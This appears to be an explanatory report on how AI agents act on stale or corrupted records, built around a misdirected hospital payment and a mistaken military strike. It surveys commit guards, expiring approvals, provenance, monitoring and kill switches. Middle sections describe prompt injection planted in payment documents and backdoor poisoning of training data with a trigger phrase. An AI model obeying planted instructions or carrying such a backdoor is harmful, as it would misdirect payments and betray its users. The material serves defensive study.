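Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. In the hospital example, an any-change guard could block a payment to Marlow because somebody had corrected another supplier's postcode. A version guard would block it if somebody had corrected Marlow's own postcode. A condition guard would let the payment through if the invoice was still unpaid and the account number unchanged.

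Zheng and colleagues built the 16 operations on a real database and forced another program to make its change at the worst possible moment.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Any-change | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

The 45.5% follows from the design of the test. Five of the eleven situations contained a dangerous change, and without a guard the unsafe write went through every time. An ordinary check in a separate step just before the write did no better, because the researchers made the change happen between the check and the write.

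When changes arrived at random instead, the separate check never let unsafe writes through on more than 0.2% of attempts in any test. With no check, writes were unsafe on 66% of attempts in the worst case reported in detail. An organisation that can't build a proper guard, for instance because the system belongs to a bank, can still get most of the benefit by checking again at the last moment. This would be less safe against an attacker who can time the change.

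None of the guards took longer than an unguarded write. The database was local, and querying a remote one would take longer, but probably still far less than the seconds a model takes to reach a decision. Unlike a human reviewer, a commit guard can therefore keep up with a fast agent.

### Hazards outside the stated conditions

The condition guard's perfect score covers only the dangers that its conditions mention. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that they had deliberately left out of the conditions, and the guard allowed all five. In one, an approval had expired, and in another, somebody had already promoted a newer snapshot. The cruder any-change and version guards can catch dangers that nobody thought of. They stopped three of the five, because in those cases the record's version number had changed.

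None of the guards stopped the other two hazards. In one, an agent deletes an unused file just as another program starts to use it. The new use appears in a separate table, so the file's own record stays at the same version. Even the any-change guard failed to detect the new use, because its counter did not cover that table.

Adding the missing condition solved only part of the problem. The improved guard blocked the deletion in all 100 trials where the other program had finished recording its use of the file, but allowed it in all 100 where the two operations overlapped, because the database was still testing an older view of the table. To eliminate the unsafe deletions, the researchers had to make both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. This works only if the owners of both programs cooperate. The hospital's contracts system,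 where the letter from Marlow's new owner ended up, would have to follow the same locking rule as the payment agent.

A version guard can also fail if the model supplies the version number. Suppose the model reads version 17 but mistakenly writes 18 in its request. If the snapshot then fails validation and moves to version 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the unsafe promotion. In the test, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model supplied the number, compared with none when the surrounding software recorded it at the time of the read.

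The models in this test were small, and most of the errors came from Phi-4-mini, which in 44% of its proposals wrote a different number from the one it had read. The others copied the number reliably and caused unsafe writes on at most 1.1% of decisions. A stronger model would probably make the mistake less often still, but ordinary software can copy a number without error, so there is no good reason to rely on a model for it.

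After a block, an agent may try the same action again. Models repeated the unsafe action 48.2% of the time when the notice contained only the fact that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the record, compared with 1.6% when it contained the condition that had failed and the current value. The guard would block a second attempt too, but a clear explanation prevents many retries.

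### Approvals that expire

Human approval can make the gap between check and action much longer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend ten credits a day and has spent nine. An agent asks a manager to approve a payment of one credit. While the manager is thinking, another agent spends the last credit. The manager then approves the first payment, which was within the limit when the agent asked, and the team ends the day having spent eleven credits.

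The system can either check the budget again when the manager answers or set the credit aside while the manager decides. Checking again is simpler, but some managers will spend time approving a payment that the system then refuses. Setting the credit aside keeps the approval valid but ties up money that another agent could have used.

An approval can also remain usable after its purpose has ended. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to one exact action and uses it up as the action takes effect, so an agent cannot reuse it later. Version numbers alone are not enough here either. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's general authority can stay the same while the approval for a particular request has become invalid.

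In some systems, nobody can check again at the last moment, or the check takes too long. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied this in simulations of five self-adjusting systems, including a wireless sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to computers. Approvals reached the system eight simulated steps after they were given. By then, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that had been correct when given were no longer valid, depending on the system.

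Their remedy estimates how long each approval will last:

estimated lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

Suppose the sensor network may lose at most 10% of its messages and currently loses 6%, and that this rate has lately changed by about one percentage point per step. The network should stay within its limit for about four steps, so the system would reject an approval that takes eight steps to arrive and choose a safer action instead. With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

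Rejecting every approval would also prevent the use of expired ones, so the reduction has to be weighed against any loss of performance. In the sensor network, the only system with reported results on this, the rule did not reduce performance on the simulation's own measure, while a fixed age limit clearly did. This is encouraging, but the rule assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, so it would fail if conditions changed suddenly. The main experiment also used approvals that were always correct at first, whereas a language model's approvals would sometimes be wrong from the start.

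Shraga and colleagues propose attaching a "freshness contract" to every approval. It would record what somebody checked and when, when the approval expires or how to test it again, and a safe action to take if it has expired. The safe action needs as much thought as the other terms, because a hospital can wait to pay a laundry invoice, but waiting can do harm in a system that is already close to its limit.

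### Guards that consult a false record

Every commit guard compares the planned action with some stored version of the facts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* explicitly limits its protection to cases with "accurate current authoritative state". Marlow's payment on 1 October would have passed all three of Zheng's guards. The invoice was unpaid, the supplier's record had not changed since the agent read it, and the account number matched the one in the hospital's file.

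A guard that checked the military's target database a millisecond before the Minab launch would also have allowed the strike, because the database still listed the school as a military building. That entry had been wrong for about ten years. To stop either action, the guard would have needed an age rule like the one described earlier, based on when somebody last compared the record with reality.

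## Tracing where a fact came from

An age rule could have stopped the payment to Marlow's old account, but only if the hospital could find out when somebody last checked the account number. Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and when, can supply that date. It can also help people distinguish genuine records from forged ones.

### What a provenance record holds

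*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, is a general format for provenance with three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a file or an account number. An activity, such as a phone call, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity or activity. Agents can be people, organisations or software, so the hospital's clerk and its payment agent both count.

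The provenance of Marlow's bank details might look like this:

| Entity | Activity that produced it | Agent responsible | Date | Comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's note of the account number | Phone call | Clerk and Marlow's bookkeeper | 4 March 2024 | – |
| First entry in the supplier file | Typing | Clerk, for the finance office | 5 March 2024 | Clerk's note |
| Entry with corrected postcode | Correction | Another clerk | January 2026 | First entry |
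| Copy that the payment agent reads | Nightly copying | Copying program | 1 October 2026 | Entry with corrected postcode |

PROV has a notation for each link, and the last one would be written `wasDerivedFrom(copy, entry2)`. A program can follow these links from the copy back to the phone call and calculate that the account number was last checked 941 days ago. To do this, it has to distinguish the call, which was a check, from the postcode correction, which was not. PROV also has a link for a "primary source", something produced by a person with direct knowledge of the subject, but W3C accepts that people may disagree about what qualifies.

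The format can also record invalidation, the moment when an entity stops being valid. One of W3C's examples is a green traffic light turning red. For Marlow's old account number, that moment was the sale in June 2026, but nobody had entered it. Most dates in PROV are optional, so the hospital could follow the standard and still leave out the date of the phone call.

The links are also limited because they lead only to a record's own sources. Full provenance for the Minab entry might have shown how old the original observation was, but it would not have led anyone to the analyst's 2019 note, because nothing in the target database came from that note.

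Somebody who can change an account number may also be able to change the record of where it came from. W3C therefore lets a provenance record have its own provenance, which shows who wrote the first record and when, but this second record also needs protection.

### What a signature adds

A digital signature makes tampering detectable. The issuer's software calculates a short fingerprint of the data and uses a secret key to produce a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature against the data, and the check fails if even one digit has changed.

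Suppose Marlow had signed its account number in March 2024. If a spreadsheet later stripped a leading zero, the hospital would notice when it checked the signature, and a fraudster without the key could not produce a valid signature for his own account. The signature would not help if the bookkeeper had typed the wrong digit before signing, or if a corrupt employee had used the key. It would also still be valid on 1 October 2026, whether or not the number was still correct, because it shows only who issued the data and that nobody has altered it since.

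After the sale, signatures could even mislead the hospital. If the seller kept the key, he could sign a new message confirming the old account. The new owner's honest letter might be signed with a key the hospital had never seen. Somebody would have to tell the hospital about the laundry's new key, just as somebody had to tell it about the account.

### Labels on untrusted data

Corrupted input can also take control of an agent through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in an invoice, email or web page. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) planted such instructions in one of the five documents supporting a payment. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted them every time. The other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, always took the false details from the corrupted document. When these four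 read all five documents together, they proposed an incorrect payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks.

One defence is to attach a label to each piece of data that stays with it as the agent works. FIDES, a system that Microsoft researchers describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), works roughly as follows:

1. When a tool reads some data, a program labels it trusted or untrusted.
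2. If the model produces something from both kinds, the result is untrusted.
3. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the program checks the labels. If untrusted data could have influenced the decision, it blocks the action.

The last step is ordinary code, so no wording in an invoice can change the outcome. But with these rules alone, an agent could do very little after reading one outside email. FIDES therefore shows the main model a placeholder instead of the untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, can read the hidden text and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, so an attacker has little room for instructions.

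Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When FIDES ran with its label checks switched off, 21 succeeded.

The perfect score partly reflects the set-up, because the researchers had labelled every field used by an attack in the collection as untrusted. A hospital has no list of the fields that attacks will use. FIDES also completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking, finishing 52.5% of the banking tasks compared with 98.8% for the ordinary agent. Many of those tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the labels prevent.

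A later system had the same difficulty. In *SPA* (2026), enforcing the labels eliminated the remaining four successful attacks out of 949 attempts, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. A hospital would have reason to accept that drop only if it considered those four attacks very dangerous.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, recovered some of the lost work by telling the model about the labels so that it could plan around them. Their agent can also ask a person to endorse a document once, instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an emailed list of ten jobs needs one request instead of ten. With the model o3-mini, the agent completed 59% of the AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50% for FIDES. However, endorsement relies heavily on one human decision, so if a clerk endorses a forged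 letter, the agent will treat it as trusted data.

Labels are also a poor defence against outdated records. Pandey and colleagues point out that labels control whether data may influence an action, not whether the data is correct. The hospital would probably label its own supplier file as trusted and a letter from an unknown new owner as untrusted. The agent would then pay the old account, and the labels would prevent the correction in the letter from affecting the payment.

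### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere much earlier, by planting documents in a model's training text. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes on text that included a few planted documents meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase.

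About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models much harder to poison. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

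These models were small by current standards, and gibberish is easier to notice than a wrong account number. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Even so, developers can't assume that a few bad documents among billions of good ones will have no effect. Labels like those in FIDES would not help, because a trained model has no record of the documents behind each answer, so the developer has to check where the documents came from before training.

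### Links that agents do not follow

Even if every provenance link works and leads to the right source, an agent that relies on hundreds of records can't check them all before it acts, so it has to choose which ones to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how well agents make that choice.

In the main scenario, an agent advising a business inherits six one-line memories, each linked to a source record. One memory states that a targeted discount hurt customer retention and must not be used again. A newer record withdrew that ban, but nobody has updated the memory. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting. The agent may check two of the six memories before it decides. If it checks the discount memory, it receives the original source and the newer record that replaced it.

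In the primary run, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose to check the decisive memory in 20% of 900 episodes. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning in that memory with neutral text, they checked it in 67%. A firm ban may have made the question look settled, though the experiment can't establish the reason for the difference.

In 150 of the episodes, the ban was out of date and the agents could use both checks as they liked. They followed the outdated memory in 116 of these (77%), almost always because they hadn't checked it. Agents that checked the decisive memory decided correctly in all 32 cases, while the others did so in only 2 of 118.

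Nakayashiki then took one of the two checks and spent it on the decisive source. The table gives the number of correct decisions.

| Test | Agent chose both checks | One check spent on the decisive source |
|---|---|---|
| Primary run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choosing a vendor | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The vendor test is a corrected version. The original text contained a contradictory deadline, and the gain with that text was smaller, from 38 to 130. Forcing the check made almost no difference to decisions when the source still agreed with the memory, so the improvement seems to come from what the newer record contained.

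The gain depended on how often a model had missed the source on its own. In the corrected vendor test, Claude Haiku 4.5 already checked the source every time, so it gained nothing. The number of checks also mattered in a separate test, where agents with one, two, three or four checks included the decisive memory 5%, 17%, 42% and 89% of the time. Random choice would have included it 17%, 33%, 50% and 67% of the time, so the agents did worse than chance with fewer than four checks.

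Next, Nakayashiki looked for a hint that would improve the agents' own choices. Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory had no clear effect. Checks of the decisive memory fell by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 11 to a rise of 3. Three of the six memories had newer sources, and agents can't tell from a date which of the changes matters.

Agents did much better with a one-sentence rule to prioritize memories that state a limit or ban on one of the options. In a set with three such memories, only one of them outdated, correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. Telling agents to check the oldest memories first had no effect.

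These were constructed scenarios with six memories each, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen in real systems. The increase from 34 to 145 measures how valuable a well-chosen check can be, but it depended on an experimenter who knew which link was decisive. A real agent would not know that.

An agent could use the one-sentence rule without it, but Nakayashiki tested the rule only where an outdated memory wrongly banned the tempting option. The records in the Marlow and Minab cases wrongly allowed an action, so an agent that checked bans first might never have looked at either record.

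### Following the links forward

Once someone discovers that a record is out of date, provenance links can help find everything that depends on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a memory system that does this. When new information arrives, a language model judges which memories it directly replaces. An ordinary program then follows the links from those memories to others and changes their status.

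In one example, an agent has a memory about a hotel's availability, a claim based on that memory, and a decision based on the claim. The agent then learns the hotel is sold out. The program marks the original memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification, and the decision as useful only as history. A similar memory that does not depend on the first stays active. At the hospital, the same method could find every pending payment that relied on Marlow's old number without holding up payments to other laundries.

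Wang and colleagues tested the system on 300 questions, and it made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best rival. The comparison was uneven because people had given the system the links in advance, and the rival did not have them. A real system would have to record the links as it ran or work them out from text, which is much harder.

The spreading may have contributed little. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11, a gap that chance would produce about 6% of the time. Each case had only six old memories, so the new information usually reached the model anyway. Spreading could matter more in a large store. Most of the improvement came from a separate step that checks the question itself for outdated assumptions, which Chao and colleagues found Gemini handled poorly. On the 100 questions with such an assumption, removing this step raised errors from 3 to 50.

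### Two copies of one source

Provenance links can also show that two apparently separate records come from the same source. If two databases each had a 5% chance of holding a false account number and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If one database copied the other, both would be wrong 5% of the time, and their agreement would be no further evidence that the number was correct.

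*Data Fusion* (2015) gives an example with five sources, two of which copy a third. A simple vote counts the third source three times, so it can outvote the other two even when it is wrong. Copying is hard to detect from the data alone, because accurate sources also agree with one another. Shared mistakes are a better clue, since independent sources seldom give the same false value. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that copying can also be indirect, as when one source copies another that copied a third.

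Pandey and colleagues measure independence by counting how many organisations an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all support for a fact. If a country's sanctions list merely repeats a United Nations entry, corrupting the UN entry removes both, so they count as one source.

If an attacker controls k of N independent sources, the true value gets at least N − k votes and a false one gets at most k. The true value is therefore certain to win only if N > 2k. A vote among three sources can withstand one corrupted source, and a vote among five can withstand two. In the payment tests, a program that applied this kind of rule to five sources let no fraudulent payments through, even when the model had treated the false document as true.

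Few real facts have that much support. Of 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions, about three-quarters were listed by a single issuing authority. Pandey and colleagues also examined 450 open-source software packages and found that 16% seemed to have three independent sources of evidence for where their code came from. But two of those sources, including a digitally signed record of how the package was built, depended on the same GitHub repository. Someone who broke into that repository could have forged both, so none of the packages had three independent sources.

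The voting rule assumes that every source the attacker has not corrupted reports the truth, and outdated records break that assumption. Suppose another hospital had also phoned Marlow in March 2024. Its file would be independent of the first hospital's, but both would have contained the same wrong account number since June 2026. The shared mistake would even look like a sign of copying. A second source can expose an outdated record only if somebody checked that source after the fact changed.

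## Which checks high-stakes agents should have to pass

No single test catches every kind of bad record, so an agent should have to pass several before it does anything irreversible. The hospital's payment to Marlow Laundry on 1 October would go through them like this:

1. The agent looks up when somebody last compared the account number with reality, and holds the payment if that was too long ago. The limit is the validity window, the longest age at which the hospital may use a record for a given decision. Marlow's number is 941 days old, so with a window of six months it fails.
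2. The agent identifies the source. Marlow's own bookkeeper gave the number to a clerk by phone, so the record passes.
3. Because the record is too old, a clerk confirms it independently. She phones the laundry on a number that did not come from the invoice, and the new owner's bookkeeper gives her the new account number.
4. The clerk enters the new number and the date of the call in the supplier file, so the correction reaches every system that reads the file.
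5. The agent checks its limits on rate and spread, such as a cap on payments per hour and on the number of payments that may rely on one unconfirmed record.
6. As the money leaves, a commit guard re-tests the safety condition, which is that the invoice is still unpaid and the account number is the one the clerk confirmed.
7. If a mistake still gets through, staff can stop the agent, either for one supplier or altogether, by a method they have practised.

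The commit guard comes after the phone call because the call takes time, and somebody else may pay the invoice in the meantime.

| Check | Fault it stops | Fault it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Records nobody has checked for a long time | A fact that changed the day after the check | Holds on many correct records |
| Source | Forged or untraceable data | An honest source that is out of date | Recording where everything came from |
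| Independent confirmation | Stale and forged records | A second source that is wrong or corrupt | Staff time and delay |
| Correction route | Repeats of a known error, including in other systems | Changes nobody reports | Staff to judge each report |
| Limits on rate and spread | Hundreds of repeats of one mistake | The first few mistakes | Backlogs on busy days |
| Safety condition at the moment of action | Changes between reading and acting | Dangers nobody listed, false stored facts | Software work |
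| Tested stop | Further harm once somebody notices | Harm already done | Interrupted service, regular drills |

Most of these checks would have allowed the payment to Marlow's old account, but the age rule would have held it and the phone call would have exposed the error. A correction route could have prevented the problem in July, if the purchasing department had used it to pass on the new owner's letter.

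The correction route is hard to design because a fraudster can also submit a "correction". One solution is to let anyone mark a record as disputed but let only the database's owner change it. The owner would have to confirm the new value first and meet a fixed deadline. Until then, the disputed record would fail the age test. A forged letter could then delay a payment but not divert it, and a genuine letter could not sit unread in another department's files. The analyst who noticed the Minab school in 2019 apparently had no such route.

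### How old is too old

The validity window follows from the formula for out-of-date records. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, a record of age A is false with a chance of 1 − e^(−λA). Let ε (epsilon) be the highest chance of error the hospital will tolerate. Setting the two equal gives e^(−λA) = 1 − ε, and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives −λA = ln(1 − ε). The window is therefore:

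A = −ln(1 − ε) / λ

If the rate of change λ is 2% a year and the tolerated error ε is 1%, then −ln(1 − ε)/λ is 0.01005/0.02 = 0.50 years, or about six months. When ε is small, dividing it by λ is accurate enough.

| Fact | Rate of change | Tolerated error | Validity window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank account | 2% a year | 1% | 6 months |
| Home address | 7% a year | 1% | 7 weeks |
| Pharmacy's stock of a drug | Once an hour | 1% | 36 seconds |
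| Use of a military building | 0.5% a year (invented) | 1% | 2 years |
| Use of a military building | 0.5% a year (invented) | 0.01% | 1 week |

The acceptable chance of error should depend on how much a mistake would cost. If a phone call costs £5 and the hospital could never recover a misdirected payment of £2,000, the call is worth making once the chance of error passes 0.25%, which happens after about six and a half weeks. For a payment of £200, the hospital could wait about 15 months. One call also protects later payments, so the hospital should call sooner if a supplier sends an invoice every week.

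Nobody can put a price on a school this way, but choosing how long data can go unchecked always means accepting some chance of error. The Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly requires targets to be revalidated every three to five years. At the invented rate in the table, that rule would leave a 1.5% to 2.5% chance that a building had changed use by the time its next check was due.

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of λ. A hospital that counts only the account changes in its own file will underestimate λ, because it misses the changes nobody reported. If the true rate is 4%, a six-month window allows twice the intended error. The window should also end as soon as anyone at the hospital hears of a related change. If they learn that Marlow has a new owner, for example, even an account number confirmed last week is no longer safe to use.

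### When nobody knows the age

Many existing records don't show when they were last checked. The agent should treat these as expired and not substitute the file's modification date.

Staff can sometimes work out a date from other evidence. If Marlow's bookkeeper sent a receipt for a payment in May, somebody at the laundry was receiving money in that account then. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence, because the seller of the laundry would have kept quiet about money that wasn't his.

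When a record has expired, the agent can still match the invoice to the order and prepare the payment, as long as it does not send the money. It might go ahead with minor, reversible tasks, such as sending a routine letter. When thousands of records have no date, staff should start with those that support the largest or most frequent payments.

### Limits, stops and overrides in financial markets

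Stock markets have detailed rules on automated limits and stops. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires American brokers to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Such a rule is not enough on its own, since this one dates from 2010 and did not prevent Knight Capital's losses in August 2012.

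The EU's rules on automated trading are more specific about the mechanism. The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires a firm to set a maximum number of repeated executions for each trading strategy. When the strategy reaches that number, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. At Knight's average of about 1,500 trades a second, a limit of 1,000 would have stopped the faulty code in less than a second.

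A firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and every year the firm must test its emergency arrangements, including shutting down a trading program. It must be able to shut down without disrupting the market, which matters because firms that withdrew together made the crash of May 2010 worse. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades, and a hospital that cancels pending payments has the same problem with those that have already left its bank.

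Firms must also compare their own records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time if the other side supplies its data that fast. A hospital could similarly check its payments against its suppliers' statements each week. Marlow's new owner would have reported an unpaid invoice within days.

The European provision on overrides may be the most useful one for other fields. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department has to verify the decision and a designated person has to authorise it. Under an equivalent rule, the commanders who reportedly ignored warnings before the Minab strike would have needed somebody outside the planning team to approve each old target individually. Approval would have been slow, so a commander might have asked for newer images instead.

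Firms still find ways around such controls. *Market Access Rule*, by FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists failings such as excluding some types of order from price checks and setting unreasonable capital limits.

Military targeting has no comparable automatic stop. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend an AI targeting system's use in similar missions until an independent review has examined the data and approvals. The military would also have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson compares this to the "error budget" some software companies use, under which they halt new releases once failures pass an agreed level.

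A stop rule would not have saved the school in Minab, but it could have protected people near later targets in the same database. However, a suspension in the middle of a war might put soldiers or other civilians at risk, and an enemy could try to trigger one with false reports. Limiting the suspension to similar missions reduces these risks. Hudson notes that a defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development, but would not require an automatic pause.

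### Rules about the data itself

None of those trading provisions limits the age of the data behind an order, but aviation rules come closer. *Annex 15* (2018), a standard from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, requires planned changes to runways, routes and radio beacons to take effect only on fixed dates 28 days apart. Pilots, controllers and chart makers must receive the information at least 28 days in advance, and the details normally can't change again for another 28 days. Urgent changes go out at once in a short notice called a NOTAM. ICAO explains that everyone involved in a flight needs to work from the same information.

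A country with no changes for a given date must send a notice confirming that. Recipients can therefore tell a month without changes from a broken feed, which a hospital can't do when a supplier's file stays the same.

However, the 28-day schedule only sets when changes take effect. It doesn't ensure that anyone has inspected the runway recently. The system also works because the authority that closes a runway has good reason to announce the closure. But Marlow's seller had a reason to say nothing, and Iran was not going to tell the Pentagon that it had turned a naval building into a school.

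Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 2013 principles on risk data, banks should produce up-to-date figures, and produce them faster in a crisis. The exact timing depends on the kind of risk.

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates data before a system goes into service. Article 10, as quoted by Davenport (2025) in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, requires the data sets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. An amendment published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 changed the article but still applies it to those data sets, which do not include the supplier file an agent reads once it is in service.

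Other articles deal with systems in use. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who understand automation bias and can stop the system, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 26 makes the organisation using the system responsible for keeping the input data it controls relevant and sufficiently representative. An outdated account number might break the rule on relevance, but none of these articles sets a maximum age for data.

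The obligations are also not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, the amendment moved the date for uses such as credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. An agent that pays laundry bills would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

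The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, British and New Zealand security agencies, covers data a system uses in operation. It recommends keeping a signed log of where data came from and every change to it, with staff able to add entries but not alter old ones. It also recommends checking regularly for drift, at intervals that depend on the application, and monitoring continuously where the stakes are high, as in healthcare.

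The guidance is better on corrupted data than on stale data. It advises organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible, but the hospital's supplier file and the military's target database were both authoritative and still out of date. It does describe one way an outdated record can help an attacker corrupt data. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and when a site's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and replace the content. An attacker can sometimes buy enough of these names to poison a data set for $60. Storing a digital fingerprint of the original content beside each address would reveal the change.

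*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks published by a group that promotes software security, also concentrates on attacks. The list includes poisoned memory, failures that spread through automated pipelines, and confident explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. It has no separate entry for a record that was once true but is now outdated. Such a record could still start a spreading failure, but the list is a catalogue of risks and sets no limit on a record's age.

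### The freshness field in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and its July 2026 version includes a freshness field. MCP's *Caching* (2026) requires a server that supplies a file or a list of tools to state how many milliseconds the agent's software may treat the result as fresh. A missing value counts as zero, so the software should treat the result as already stale, a sensible way to handle data of unknown age.

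*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed a freshness field so that software can keep a local copy of a list without requesting it repeatedly. Without the field, a list that changes once a day looks the same as one that changes every second.

The field would not have helped with Marlow. The freshness period starts when the agent's software receives the data, so an account number last checked 941 days ago could count as fresh for the next five minutes. The requirement also covers only lists, stored files and a server's description of itself. If the agent gets the number by calling a tool that searches the supplier database, the server need not give a freshness value. Software may also keep using an expired copy if it can't fetch a new one, and the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lets it ignore the field altogether.

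The Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) describes another optional field, which gives the date a file was last modified. For Marlow's record that would be January 2026, when somebody corrected the postcode. A third field, for the date somebody last checked the fact against reality, would be easy to add to the standard, but getting organisations to fill it in honestly would take much more work.

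### Rules that set a maximum age

The laws of war do not set a maximum age for target data either. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that armed forces must do everything feasible to verify a target, but that there is no fixed list of measures because every attack is different. It argues that the military could probably have identified the school, since journalists did so from public sources. That argument makes it easier to judge the strike afterwards, but an expiry date on each entry would be more useful to an officer preparing a target list.

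Maximum ages for data exist, such as the 90-day rule for health insurers' directories and the Defense Intelligence Agency's reported limit of three to five years for targets, but neither worked very well.

In both cases, the organisation could miss the deadline and carry on using the record. A European trading firm's limit on repeated executions, by contrast, switches the system off automatically. A maximum age should work the same way, so that an expired record blocks the payment or strike until somebody confirms it or signs an override.

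### Three proposals and their costs

Reformers disagree about what to do first. Some would restore the time people had for checking before decisions were automated. Others would automate the checking too, or repair the databases before addressing speed.

The best argument for giving people time to check a decision is that they know things no database contains, such as the van driver's news that the laundry had a new owner. Given a few hours, they may also notice a danger that no programmer listed. But extra time helps only if reviewers get new information, as the repeated reviews of the Minab entry showed, and it is expensive. If an agent makes 2,000 payments a day and a clerk spends five minutes confirming each one, the hospital needs about 167 hours of work a day, or 24 clerks.

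Fatigue doesn't affect automated checks, so they can test every payment. A commit guard adds a fraction of a millisecond. Software can also search public listings for signs that a building is now a school, as the revised Maven apparently does. But a program can compare a record only with other records, which may all lack the new fact.

Repairing the database improves every decision that relies on it, whether a person or a machine makes it, and doesn't delay the action itself. It would have prevented both the Marlow payment and the Minab strike. But the work never ends, because the world keeps changing. The military's replacement for its target database is years late, and commanders did not wait for it before going to war. An organisation that promises to fix its data first may still run a fast system on bad data for years.

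The three checks work better together than alone. Suppose the hospital has 5,000 suppliers and a six-month window. Software can find the expired records, leaving clerks to make about 10,000 calls a year, or 40 each working day. At five minutes a call, that would take one clerk about half of each day, rather than requiring 24 clerks. Each call also updates the database. The first round would take more work. If the hospital has been reviewing its records every five years, about 4,500 of them will already be too old, and checking those would take one clerk roughly eleven weeks.

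With λ at 2%, only about 100 of the 10,000 calls will reveal a changed account, so about 99% of holds will be on correct records. Staff who see this every day will be tempted to approve expired records without calling, or to ask for the check to be switched off. A strict check that would catch 90% of errors catches only 45% if staff bypass it half the time, which is worse than a looser check that catches 60% and that staff don't bypass. The hospital could lengthen the window for small payments, make calls before invoices arrive so that fewer suppliers have to wait, and count overrides so that managers can see when a check is failing.

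Waiting can also do more harm than the error it prevents. If an ambulance service has a patient's address on file and there is a 5% chance that it is out of date, the crew should set off without waiting for confirmation, and the call handler should ask for the address while they drive. If the patient can't speak, the address on file is still the best one available. A late laundry payment does little harm, so the hospital can wait for a phone call. A planned strike on a building that has been on a target list for years can usually wait for a new satellite image.
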